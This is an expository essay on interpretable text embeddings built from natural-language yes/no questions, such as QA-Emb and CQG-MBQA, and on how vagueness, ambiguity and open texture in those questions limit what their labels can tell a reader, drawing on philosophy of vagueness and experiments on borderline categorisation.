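# Vagueness and ambiguity of natural-language questions as a limit on interpretability

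## How a yes/no question becomes a dimension of a representation

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, what a machine-learning model or a brain does with the information it receives. Some methods describe a text, a network's internal state or a stretch of brain activity by the answers to a list of yes/no questions in ordinary language, such as "Does the input mention time?" A person then interprets the description by reading the questions. But ordinary words leave some cases undecided, so two people, or two language models, can answer the same question differently in those cases. When that happens, the description is less precise than its wording suggests.

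### Dimensions that a person can read

A representation is a list of numbers that stands for something, such as a sentence, a picture or two seconds of a spoken story. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or coordinate. Texts are usually represented by embeddings, which a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can compare two texts by measuring how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Document search and automatic topic sorting rely on this comparison.

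The individual dimensions of a modern embedding, however, have no meaning that anyone can put into words. A neural network learns hundreds or thousands of numbers jointly during training, and no one can say why the 212th is high for one sentence and low for another. This is acceptable in a search engine, but *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024) points to law and medicine as fields where users need to know why a system judged two texts to be alike. The problem is more serious in science, where interpretation is often the whole purpose. A neuroscientist who uses an opaque embedding to predict brain responses to a story still cannot say which feature of the story drove them.

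Readable embeddings existed before language models could answer questions. The simplest ones count words. Eng1000, a more refined embedding from brain-imaging work in 2016, has 985 features, each measuring how strongly a text's words tend to occur near one particular English word. Anyone can look up what a feature refers to, but the embedding treats words individually and misses most of the meaning that comes from how a sentence combines them.

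A question-labelled dimension is a coordinate whose value is the answer to a stated natural-language question. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. Three questions are asked of a sentence reporting a study that found exercise good for health: whether it is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research. The answers yes, no, yes become the list [1, 0, 1]. A few thousand such questions produce a usable embedding in which every coordinate has a plain-English label.

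### QA-Emb: predicting brain responses from answers

Experts can write the questions by hand, as they did for ChiLL, a 2023 system that used yes/no questions about patients' clinical notes. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues had a large language model (LLM) write the questions as well as answer them. They tested their method, QA-Emb (question-answering embeddings), on predicting how a listener's brain responds to a story.

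The team first used six prompts to ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for candidate questions. In one, they requested 500 varied questions about the semantic properties of an input. In another, they told the model to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in a third, they gave it sentences from the stories and asked for questions about properties that several of them shared. This produced 674 candidates.

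Two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered the questions for each snippet of the story, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The researchers used two prompt formats, one of which included five worked answers, and averaged the results because that made the predictions slightly better. When the answers differ, the coordinate takes a value between 0 and 1, with nothing to show that it came from a disagreement. The snippets are another source of ambiguity, because each consists of the ten words before a given moment in the story, while most of the questions are about "the sentence". Ten words of speech often begin in the middle of one sentence and end in the middle of the next, so the model often has to answer from fragments of two sentences.

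The version published at NeurIPS, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, includes a diagram that illustrates the step with a slightly longer passage: "I started to walk in this beautiful neighborhood. It was 10:30 at night". The passage gets a 1 for mentioning time and a 0 for dialogue, which no one would dispute. It also gets a 1 for mentioning a specific location or place and a 0 for describing a sensory experience. A careful person could instead answer no to the location question, because the passage never names the neighbourhood, or yes to the sensory question, because it calls the neighbourhood beautiful.

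What remains is to choose among the questions and connect them to the brain. Write $v_Q(x)$ for the list of answers that a question set $Q$ gives for a snippet $x$, and $Y$ for the recorded brain response. QA-Emb looks for

$$\min_{Q}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i \lVert Y^{(i)}-\theta^{T}v_Q(X^{(i)})\rVert+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2 .$$

The inner part is ridge regression. For each measured response, it finds weights $\theta$, one per question, that bring the weighted sum of answers close to the recording. The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights so that the model does not fit noise. The outer part is a search over all possible sets of questions, which has no direct solution. QA-Emb instead starts from the 674 candidates and uses a statistical filter called Elastic net to discard questions that add little to the prediction. Questions are therefore kept because the 0s and 1s that the answering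 models assign to them are useful for prediction, regardless of what the questions mean to a person.

The data came from three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of narrative podcasts in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. The scans divide each brain into roughly 100,000 small volumes called voxels. To fit the regression, the team compressed the voxel data to 100 components. They then translated the predictions back into voxels and compared them with the recordings for two stories that were not used in the fitting.

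QA-Emb's predictions had a correlation of 0.116 with the recordings, averaged over voxels and listeners. This is low in absolute terms, but the average includes many voxels with little role in language. QA-Emb did 26% better than Eng1000 and 5% better than BERT, an opaque language model from 2018, but 7% worse than the best LLaMA embedding. In a single listener, QA-Emb reached 0.122 with only 29 questions, while Eng1000 reached 0.118 with all 985 of its features.

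Those 29 questions fit on one page, and Benara and colleagues call the list a human-readable description of the entire model. The question with the largest average weight is whether the sentence expresses scepticism or disbelief. Others concern relationships between people, numerical information and grammatical complexity. Some are oddly similar, with three about dialogue, three about sensations or sensory experience, and two that differ only in whether the sentence "mentions" or "references" a specific location or place. Elastic net tends to keep correlated features together, so the presence of both location questions does not prove that the models answered them differently. But a reader can't tell from the wording what distinguishes the two.

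### CQG-MBQA: questions from contrasts, answers from a classifier

QA-Emb needs a separate model call for each question about each text, and it needs prompts tailored to the task. Sun and colleagues built CQG-MBQA to remove both requirements. They also say that questions generated with QA-Emb's method are often too generic, so a large share of texts get a yes.

To avoid generic questions, the researchers look for questions that distinguish a group of texts from similar ones. Suppose we want to separate whales and dolphins from sharks, rays, giraffes and deer. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. "Does it hunt by echolocation?" separates whales and dolphins from the other animals, and it also extends sensibly to bats, which were not in the set. The researchers sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters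 using an existing opaque embedding. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, six texts from the cluster, 18 from the nearest neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. They asked it for ten simple questions whose answer was yes for all six texts and no for all the others. The prompt discouraged "and" and "or" because in early trials the model tended to join two conditions instead of finding a property the six texts shared.

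The researchers then filtered the questions by having GPT-4o-mini answer each new one for ten further texts, five from the cluster and five from outside it. A question's score was the share of yeses among the first five minus the share among the other five. The researchers kept up to four high-scoring questions per cluster and dropped near-duplicates, which left 9,614. Because the score depends only on GPT-4o-mini's answers, a question could get the top score even if a person would answer it differently for some of the texts. Later readers also see only the one-sentence question, without the 36 contrasting texts that showed what distinction it was meant to draw when the model wrote it.

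This method answers the questions differently from QA-Emb. Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a standard search collection would cost an estimated $244,551. Instead, GPT-4o-mini answers each question for about 1,000 texts, and its answers are used to train a small classifier for each question. The classifiers take an opaque embedding of the text as input. This reduces the cost to about $41. The classifiers closely imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, but they never process the words of the question. For the classifier behind dimension 283, "Is the article intended for educational purposes?" is only a label on a column of training examples.

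Such a classifier outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Oda and colleagues, who build on the same design, write this out as

$$a_i(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the predicted probability of a yes to question $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. In their tests on text similarity, clustering and search, performance peaked at a threshold of around 0.3. At that setting the embedding records a yes for a text even when the classifier puts the chance of a yes at only one in three. The authors warn that too low a threshold may widen the gap between the model's standards and a person's, with the model recording a yes where a human would say no. So the setting that works best on the benchmarks need not be the one that best matches the label.

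Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QIME*, went further in the medical domain with a version of their system that has no answering step. It computes how similar a text is to each of 8,855 medical questions, sets the 256 most similar to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. A 1 therefore means that the question is relevant to the text, as the paper's definition states, and a question can be relevant even if its answer isn't yes. In the paper's example, a note describes a lung cancer patient with chest pain whose scan showed that the cancer had spread. One of the top-rated dimensions is a question about evidence of bacterial infection in the heart valves or cardiac tissue, though the note mentions no infection. The version without answers still beat the version with trained classifiers on average in the clustering and search benchmarks.

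### Three uses of a question

CQG-MBQA and QIME build an embedding from the answers and use it to compare texts. To see why a system rates two texts as similar, a user looks at the questions on which both have a 1. In the similarity tests, an average pair shares 449 such questions with CQG-MBQA, and 1,467 when the questions come from QA-Emb-style prompts.

In the brain-imaging work, a language model answers questions about the story, and a regression then finds which voxels in the existing scans rise and fall in activity with the answers. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, a follow-up to QA-Emb from an overlapping team, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) treat each question as a small scientific theory. For example, the claim that some brain areas respond selectively to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?" They reduced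 606 such questions to 35 and reported predictions 12.0% better than those from LLaMA embeddings, in a test that included five new listeners.

The map depends on what the answering model counted as a yes. Singh and colleagues had to match their questions to keywords to compare their maps with a database of earlier brain studies, and they note that the keyword "time" may pick out experiments in which people judge or produce intervals, rather than language about time. People also dispute what such a map explains, even when they agree on the words. One reviewer, in *Open reviews* (2026), grants that some voxels will track whether a story describes a journey, but doubts that the word "journey" explains why. The reviewer adds that one could mix the 35 coordinates into 35 new ones, predict equally well, and get different weights with different interpretations. On this view, the questions are convenient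 for the experimenter but may have no special standing in the brain. The reviewer also points out that the advantage over LLaMA was inconsistent, with LLaMA clearly ahead for one of the three original listeners.

The newest use puts the question to a decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) developed this into a general-purpose tool, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. Researchers capture the activations of the model under study as it reads a prompt. They then insert those activations at placeholder positions in the decoder's own prompt, followed by a question, and the decoder generates an answer. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the training set held about one million constructed examples, including yes/no classification tasks.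 For LatentQA, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, another language model wrote both the training questions and their answers, so where a decoder draws the line between yes and no depends at least partly on that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the decoder can put it into words, a complication that text-based methods do not face.

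### Asker, answerer and reader

Every question-labelled dimension involves three roles. The asker writes the question, the answerer (a person or a model) answers it, and the reader later interprets the dimension from the question's wording. One person could fill all three roles, as when a scholar codes interviews with her own scheme, but in the systems above the roles are nearly always separate.

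| Method | Asker | Answerer | What a 1 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B | a yes about a ten-word snippet |
| CQG-MBQA | GPT-4o-mini, shown contrasting texts | a classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers | a predicted probability of yes above the threshold |
| QIME without classifiers | an LLM given medical concepts | a similarity ranking | a place among the 256 most similar questions |
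| Activation oracle | whoever inspects the model | a language model trained on activations | a generated yes, where the question is yes/no |

The answer function of an answerer $A$ for a question $q$, written $a_q^A$, is the rule by which $A$ assigns yes or no to every possible input. People rarely write this rule down. It is implicit in a person's habits of usage, or in a model's weights together with the prompt and any threshold. The extension of a word or question is the set of inputs to which it applies, and an answer function gives one answerer's version of that set, $\{x : a_q^A(x)=1\}$. A borderline case is an input for which competent speakers who know the facts may answer either way. "It was 10:30 at night" is clearly in the extension of "mentions time". "We were younger then" is arguably a borderline case, and a person who answers no has not misunderstood the question.

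The reader also has an answer function, $a_q^R$, and uses it without noticing. A reader who sees a high weight for "Does the input mention time?" pictures the kind of sentence for which they would answer yes. The interpretation is sound to the extent that $a_q^A$ and $a_q^R$ agree on the inputs in question. This agreement can be called a shared reading. The asker, the answerer and the reader share the wording but may not share the answer function, and neither the wording nor the column of 0s and 1s contains enough information to check whether they do.

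Researchers in this area recognise a version of the problem, mostly as one of accuracy. Benara and colleagues say that wrong answers make the explanation less faithful, and their models did make mistakes, such as answering yes to "Is the input about math research?" for papers from other quantitative fields. Singh and colleagues expect the difficulty to shrink as language models improve. That seems right for plain errors, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than the two that answered the questions for QA-Emb. Oda and colleagues say that question-based embeddings leave less room for people to interpret them differently than dense lists of similarity scores do, because they consist mostly of 0s. The comparison is plausible, but they did not test it on people, and they say that judging the questions properly needs a more comprehensive human evaluation. Neither argument covers borderline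 cases, where competent speakers may say either yes or no and a better model cannot be more accurate because there is no correct answer.

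## Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture in a single question

One of QA-Emb's questions shows a problem beyond borderline cases. "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" ranks tenth by average weight among the 29 questions that the method kept. Benara and colleagues single it out because the map of its weights across the cortex looks strikingly like the language network, a set of brain regions that neuroscientists locate by comparing responses to sentences with responses to nonwords. Whether this map is evidence that these regions respond to grammatical complexity depends on what the answering models classified as complex.

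The prompts gave the models little guidance on how to interpret the questions. They define none of the words in the questions, and the five worked answers in the longer prompt concern laughter, cooking, figurative language, sport and confusion. One of these answers uses the fragment "he takes too long in there getting the pans from". A person asked whether that fragment is grammatically complex could hesitate for several unrelated reasons, which call for different remedies.

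### Several meanings, and no cutoff

In school grammar, a complex sentence contains a subordinate clause. "I left because it rained" is complex in this sense, though a four-year-old could say it. Other people call a sentence complex if it is hard to follow, or if it has phrases packed inside other phrases. "The man with the dog from the house by the station waved" has no subordinate clause, so it is simple in school grammar, but a listener has to work out what belongs to what. Asked whether each sentence is complex, someone using the school definition would say yes to the first and no to the second, while someone thinking of packed phrases would give the opposite answers.

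A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings, and vague when a single meaning has no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes the two by the interpreter's task, which is to select a meaning for an ambiguous term and to decide whether a particular case falls under a vague one. Many words require both. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after an interpreter settles on emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a given remark causes it.

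"Complex" works the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that it means hard to follow. The nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built" begins with a sentence that nobody finds hard and gets longer with each verse, until the last one strains the memory. No one can say at which verse the sentence becomes complex, because no single addition seems to make the difference. This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. If taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain should be a heap too. There is also no sharp point at which the doubtful verses begin. In the schoolbook sense, though, every verse is clearly complex, because even "This is the house that Jack built" contains a subordinate clause.

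Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats a vague word as one with an open threshold. "Tall" means taller than some height $t$, and the language does not fix $t$. In his illustration, $t$ comes from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5, so the probability that a man of height $h$ counts as tall is

$$P(t<h)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{h-180}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives one half at 180 cm and about 84% at 185 cm. An answerer who always applies the same cutoff produces a sudden step from no to yes, and the smooth curve appears only when cutoffs vary. A column of 0s and 1s from one answerer therefore contains no trace of where other people would have put the step.

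The philosopher Kit Fine separated vagueness from its neighbours with some invented words for whole numbers. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, defines them as follows:

- A number is nice₁ if it is greater than 15, and it is not nice₁ if it is less than 13.
- Nice₂ has two separate definitions. On one, a number is nice₂ if and only if it is greater than 15, and on the other, if and only if it is greater than 14.
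- A number is nice₃ if and only if it is greater than 15.

Fine calls nice₁ vague because it has too little meaning to settle whether 13, 14 and 15 qualify. Nice₂ has too much meaning, since 15 qualifies under one of its definitions but not the other. Nice₃ is merely general, because it applies to infinitely many numbers but leaves no doubt about any of them. A question can also be general without being vague. The answer to "Does the text contain a verb?" would be yes for nearly every text, which makes the question a poor dimension, but people would rarely disagree about the answer.

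The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness determines what the writer of a question can fix without leaving ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "child", which can mean someone's offspring or a young person. A speaker can clear up this ambiguity by stating which they meant, since both meanings are already in the language. But a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that replaces the ordinary meaning with a more precise one.

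Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in how new information should affect an answer. Suppose someone calls "I left because it rained" complex because it has a subordinate clause. Learning that other people use "complex" for sentences that are hard to follow gives them no reason to withdraw their answer. But if they called a middle verse of the nursery rhyme hard to follow and then learned that it is a borderline case, they should become less confident.

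Vagueness and ambiguity aren't always easy to separate. Égré counts vagueness as a kind of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible precise interpretations. Those of "tall" are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. He adds that some vague words, such as "intelligent", leave open which features matter and how much weight each should get. Length and packed phrases could both be features of one loose idea of complexity. The schoolbook meaning seems to be separate, since textbooks define it and very easy sentences satisfy it.

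### Complex for whom, and compared with what

Some disagreements come from missing context. In the standard example, used in Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006), the same man can be tall among male accountants and short among professional basketball players. Likewise, a sentence can be complex for a podcast but simple for a contract, or hard for a young child but easy for the adult in the scanner. GPT-4 had some of this context when it wrote QA-Emb's questions, because several of its prompts mentioned sentences from a first-person story. The prompts for answering the questions never specify a comparison. A model might infer one from the worked answers, which all use snippets of informal narrative, but a reader of the finished list sees neither those answers nor GPT-4's prompts.

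Context can greatly shift the boundary of a vague word. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) fits a model to ratings of how well phrases such as "just" and "recently" suit something that happened a given time ago. The ratings came from native English speakers, 100 for each of six events, and the model gives each event its own time scale. The scale was 935 minutes, or about 16 hours, for brushing one's teeth and about four and a half years for a marriage. Someone who answers "Does the sentence describe a recent event?" could reasonably say yes for a wedding two months ago and no for a toothbrushing two days ago.

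Naming the comparison removes this source of disagreement but not the vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases, and "complex for a spoken story" would have them too.

The word "sentence" adds another difficulty, because it can be unclear where one sentence ends and the next begins. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) distinguishes this kind of problem from deciding what kind of thing something is. For example, people may agree that an arid region with a slightly damper valley running through it is desert, but disagree about whether it is one desert or two. Sentences in speech are similarly hard to count, because storytellers often join clauses with "and" for a minute or more. QA-Emb's snippets make the problem worse because they often cut across sentences.

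### Overlapping words are not yet vague

Wavering between answers is not always a sign of vagueness, though the economist Barton Lipman proposed a definition that treats it as one. Under his definition, a language is vague if a speaker describes the same thing sometimes with one word and sometimes with another. Suppose people come in three heights, 180, 185 and 190 cm, and the only words are "short" and "tall". The language is vague in Lipman's sense if a speaker calls the middle height "tall" half the time and "short" the other half.

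Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply with an example from geometry. A square is a rectangle, because all its angles are right angles, and also a rhombus, because all its sides are equal. A speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half satisfies Lipman's definition, even though both words have exact mathematical meanings and a square is a clear case of each. Égré and Spector conclude that Lipman's approach does not distinguish using a word vaguely from using a vague word.

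The similar questions in QA-Emb's list, such as those about dialogue, also overlap, but that alone does not make any of them vague. In QA-Emb, a model answers each question separately, so a square would get a 1 for both "Is it a rectangle?" and "Is it a rhombus?" If an answerer had to pick the single best label for each input, the answers could vary even though every label was precise. Unreliable answers alone don't show that a question is vague either. If a model gives different answers on different days to "Is this number even?", the fault is in the model, because "even" has an exact meaning.

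### Inputs that nobody had in mind

Now suppose someone runs the same question over posts from a programming forum, and one input is ten lines of code with a loop inside another loop. Code has a grammar, which is stricter than that of English, and this piece contains nested structures, but it has no sentences in the ordinary sense. People gave the phrase "grammatically complex" its meaning by using it to talk about human languages, so they never had to decide whether it applies to code like this.

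The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility open texture in "Verifiability" (1945), which Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by going in, seeing it, stroking it and getting it to purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the established use of "cat" would not determine whether it was an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species. His other example is gold, which scientists could define by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. If a substance passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation, they might have to change the definition. Waismann argues that we define a word in the respects that matter to us at the time and overlook the rest.

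He insisted that this differs from vagueness. People already use "heap" and "pink" inconsistently, and more accurate rules would help. "Gold" may have no doubtful cases at present, yet no rule can close "all the possible gaps through which a doubt may seep in". Fine restates the distinction without referring to doubt. A word is vague in one sense if it has borderline cases and in another if it could have them. If every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it could still have them. A question can therefore work perfectly on one collection of texts and fail on the next. Even if every answerer agreed about every fragment of the podcast stories, we would not know how they would answer the question about code.

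Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often shows when something speakers had taken for granted stops being true. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, "mother" seemed clear as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, normally, raised it. Once medicine could separate these roles, the question of which woman was the real mother had no good answer. The question about grammatical complexity similarly depends on the input being a sentence, which computer code isn't.

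*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* finds that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and in the cat example he does confuse whether the word applies with whether anyone can be certain that it does. Other critics hold that words for natural kinds have no open texture because science will discover their real boundaries. On this view, "gold" referred to the element with a certain atomic number even before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they point out that people classify for different purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while in biology it makes more sense to group them with oranges.

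The question's map resembles the language network, but this resemblance doesn't give brain science a similar way to find a real boundary for "grammatically complex". Researchers locate the network by contrasting sentences with nonwords, and a very simple sentence works as well for this as a complex one. The resemblance is therefore no reason to prefer one meaning of "complex" to another, let alone a particular cutoff.

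Trained classifiers may hide the problem further. Égré describes a symptom of open texture in machine learning, where a new example fits none of the existing categories, so even the most probable category gets a very low probability. A yes/no classifier, like those in CQG-MBQA, can't show this symptom because the probabilities of yes and no add up to one, so the larger is always at least one half.

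### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long had to apply general words to cases that a rule's drafters never considered. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) discusses a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all. Around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. The penumbra includes both familiar doubtful cases and the new ones that human invention keeps producing.

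Hart writes that in the penumbra the classifier must make "a decision which is not dictated to him". Neither the roller skates themselves nor the wording of the rule settles whether they are vehicles, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences. Hart did not think such decisions had to be arbitrary. There can be good reasons, though not proof, for holding that an aeroplane is not a vehicle for the purpose of the rule.

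A language model that answers yes or no in the penumbra also decides something the wording leaves open, but it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for that decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term ambiguity collapse for cases in which a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They note that when institutions do the same, they usually follow a recognisable procedure, leave reasons on record and allow others to contest the result. One of QA-Emb's two prompts asks for an explanation after the yes or no, but the method needs only the first word of the reply, and the embedding cannot record reasons.

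Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who debated Hart, thought the problem affected the core as well. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial. In ordinary talk, the truck is plainly a vehicle. Fuller argued that we could not know whether the rule covered it, or even whether it counted as a vehicle in this context, without considering what the rule was for.

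The same argument applies to questions. If the question is whether "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" contains a subordinate clause, the answer is clearly yes by the schoolbook definition. A neuroscientist who wants to know how hard the listener's brain is working on the grammar might prefer a no, because most listeners know the saying by heart. The models that answered QA-Emb's questions had no information about this purpose. Hart's core probably holds for most inputs and most questions, but Fuller's example suggests that it may not be the same for every use.

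### What the theories of vagueness imply for a label

Philosophers disagree about whether a borderline question has a correct answer, and their theories imply different accounts of what the label on a dimension can mean.

According to epistemicism, every vague word has a sharp boundary, and vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Timothy Williamson, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that the boundary depends on how many speakers use the word, in a way as unpredictable as long-term weather. He explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. We can know that a person of a certain age in days is a child only if a person one day older is also a child, since otherwise we would be right only by luck. So no one can know which day is the last day of childhood, even if there is one.

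If Williamson is right, "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" does pick out an exact set of inputs, at least once its meaning and its comparison are clear. When two people disagree about a borderline case, one of them is wrong, and a better model could in principle be more accurate. This appears to rescue the label. But suppose that difficulty is measurable, that the true boundary lies at $t^*$, and that the answerer and the reader, who cannot know this, put it at $t_A$ and $t_R$. They give different answers to every input whose difficulty $d(x)$ satisfies

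$$\min(t_A,t_R)<d(x)\le\max(t_A,t_R).$$

The true boundary $t^*$ does not appear in the expression, so moving it changes who is right but not how often the two disagree. If no one can know where the boundary is, its existence can't make people agree more often.

An epistemicist might reply that a model trained on the writing of millions of people is better placed than any individual to track the usage that fixes the boundary. Perhaps it is, but no one could check, because no one has the correct answers for borderline cases. The reader would also still be relying on a private guess. Kenneweg and colleagues adopt Williamson's theory for their model and use probabilities to represent uncertainty about the boundary. But they fit those probabilities to people's ratings, so they measure how opinions are spread, which is useful but does not locate the boundary.

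Fine's theory, supervaluationism, starts from the different ways in which someone could make a vague word precise without contradicting its clear uses. Each of these is a sharpening. Let $S$ be the set of admissible sharpenings of a question $q$, and let $q_s(x)$ be the answer for input $x$ on sharpening $s$. Then

$$x \text{ is }\begin{cases}\text{a definite yes} & \text{if } q_s(x)=1 \text{ for every } s\in S\\ \text{a definite no} & \text{if } q_s(x)=0 \text{ for every } s\in S\\ \text{neither} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

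On this account, the label names a family of precise questions. An answerer with a consistent cutoff has in effect chosen one of them, but the reader does not know which. The reader can safely conclude from a 1 only that the input is not a definite no. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez use "standpoint" for the set of sharpenings that fits a particular point of view, and a reader who knew the answerer's standpoint could conclude more.

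Fine's theory also constrains how the answers to different questions fit together. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening allows both. Fine calls such relations penumbral connections. QA-Emb's list contains a likely example in "Is time mentioned in the input?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific time or date?" However one sharpens the two together, a sentence that references a specific time also mentions time. A yes to the narrower question should therefore never accompany a no to the broader one, but nothing in QA-Emb prevents that combination.

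A well-known objection to supervaluationism is that it makes some odd statements true. On every sharpening there is a first verse at which "The House That Jack Built" becomes complex, so the statement that there is such a verse counts as true. Supervaluationists then have to add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold. Fine himself has since questioned whether an isolated borderline case is logically possible.

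Many computer scientists prefer degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, "This sentence is complex" can be true to degree 0.7, so a coordinate between 0 and 1 seems a natural way to represent it. The theory fits the impression that the verses become complex gradually. But it handles combinations badly. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so if the blob is pink to degree 0.5 and red to degree 0.5, "The blob is pink and red" is also true to degree 0.5. Fine argued that this sentence should be plainly false.

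An averaged value of 0.5 in QA-Emb could indicate a moderate degree of complexity. It could equally mean that two models gave opposite answers with complete confidence because one interpreted the question as being about subordinate clauses and the other as being about difficulty. In that case, the average does not measure a degree of either property.

Shapiro's view is the most permissive. He argues that in some cases a competent speaker can go either way without misusing the word or getting the facts wrong, and that what the word applies to can shift during a conversation. Two answerers who disagreed about whether a label fits a borderline case could then both be using it correctly. In conversation, people can keep track of such decisions. If one person calls a man tall and nobody objects, the others have some reason to call a taller man tall as well. A model that gets each fragment in a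 fresh prompt has no record of earlier decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this freedom to answer borderline cases either way. A captain who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" can no longer claim to know that it is seaworthy, whereas a writer who spells "judgment" does not lose confidence on learning that "judgement" is also acceptable. If both answers about the ferry were permissible, it is hard to see why the captain should have any doubts. This is a good argument against treating borderline answers as a matter of taste, and experiments on how people judge such cases also bear on it. But it does not make the label any more precise. If neither answer is warranted, anyone who has to say yes or no is guessing, and the reader might well have guessed differently.

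### What each source of disagreement calls for

Choosing one meaning resolves an ambiguity and is usually easy. "Does the sentence contain a subordinate clause?" is no longer than the original question and rules out reading "complex" as "hard to follow". Adding a few words, such as "compared with other sentences in spoken stories", supplies missing context.

A vague term needs a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Such a rule goes beyond the word's ordinary meaning, so there is no point in asking whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging it by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much existing usage it preserves. For grammatical complexity, the rule might be "at least two subordinate clauses". But the new wording can also be unclear. In the fragment about the pans, "getting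 the pans from" has a verb but no tense and no subject, and grammar books differ on whether such a phrase is a clause. The asker can settle that too, and after a few rounds the remaining unclear cases may be too rare to matter for the asker's purpose.

The asker can't prepare for open texture in this way, because they don't know which cases will come up. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community faced with an unexpected case can decide it either way, let the word acquire two uses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Each of these requires someone to notice that the case is unusual. Software that returns a 0 or a 1 for any text will process code, emoji and half-finished sentences without stopping. Anyone applying an old question to new material therefore has to read some of it, decide how to treat the odd cases, and record those decisions where later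 readers of the dimension can find them.

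## How people answer borderline cases

A philosopher can show with one good example that a word has borderline cases, but it takes experiments to find out how often people disagree about such cases and whether they know they disagree. Linguists and psychologists have run these experiments since the 1970s, mostly with everyday nouns such as "cup", "fruit" and "furniture".

### Where disagreement gathers

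In 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels of different heights and widths and asked them to name each one. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) reports that Labov's participants named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed about those in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup.

Labov summed up the pattern in a definition of "cup". Take a round vessel whose ratio of width to depth is $1\pm r$, so that $r$ measures how far it is from being as wide as it is deep. Up to some value $r_b$, people regularly call it a cup, and beyond a larger value $r_t$ nobody does. In between, they call it a cup with probability

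$$P(\text{cup})=\frac{r_t-r}{r_t-r_b}.$$

The value of $r_b$ rises with each additional cup-like feature, such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks. A handle and a saucer may therefore make a wide vessel clearly a cup when people would otherwise disagree about it.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. A separate group of 24 rated how typical each item was. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends. Across all the pairs, 17% of answers went against the majority, according to *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019).

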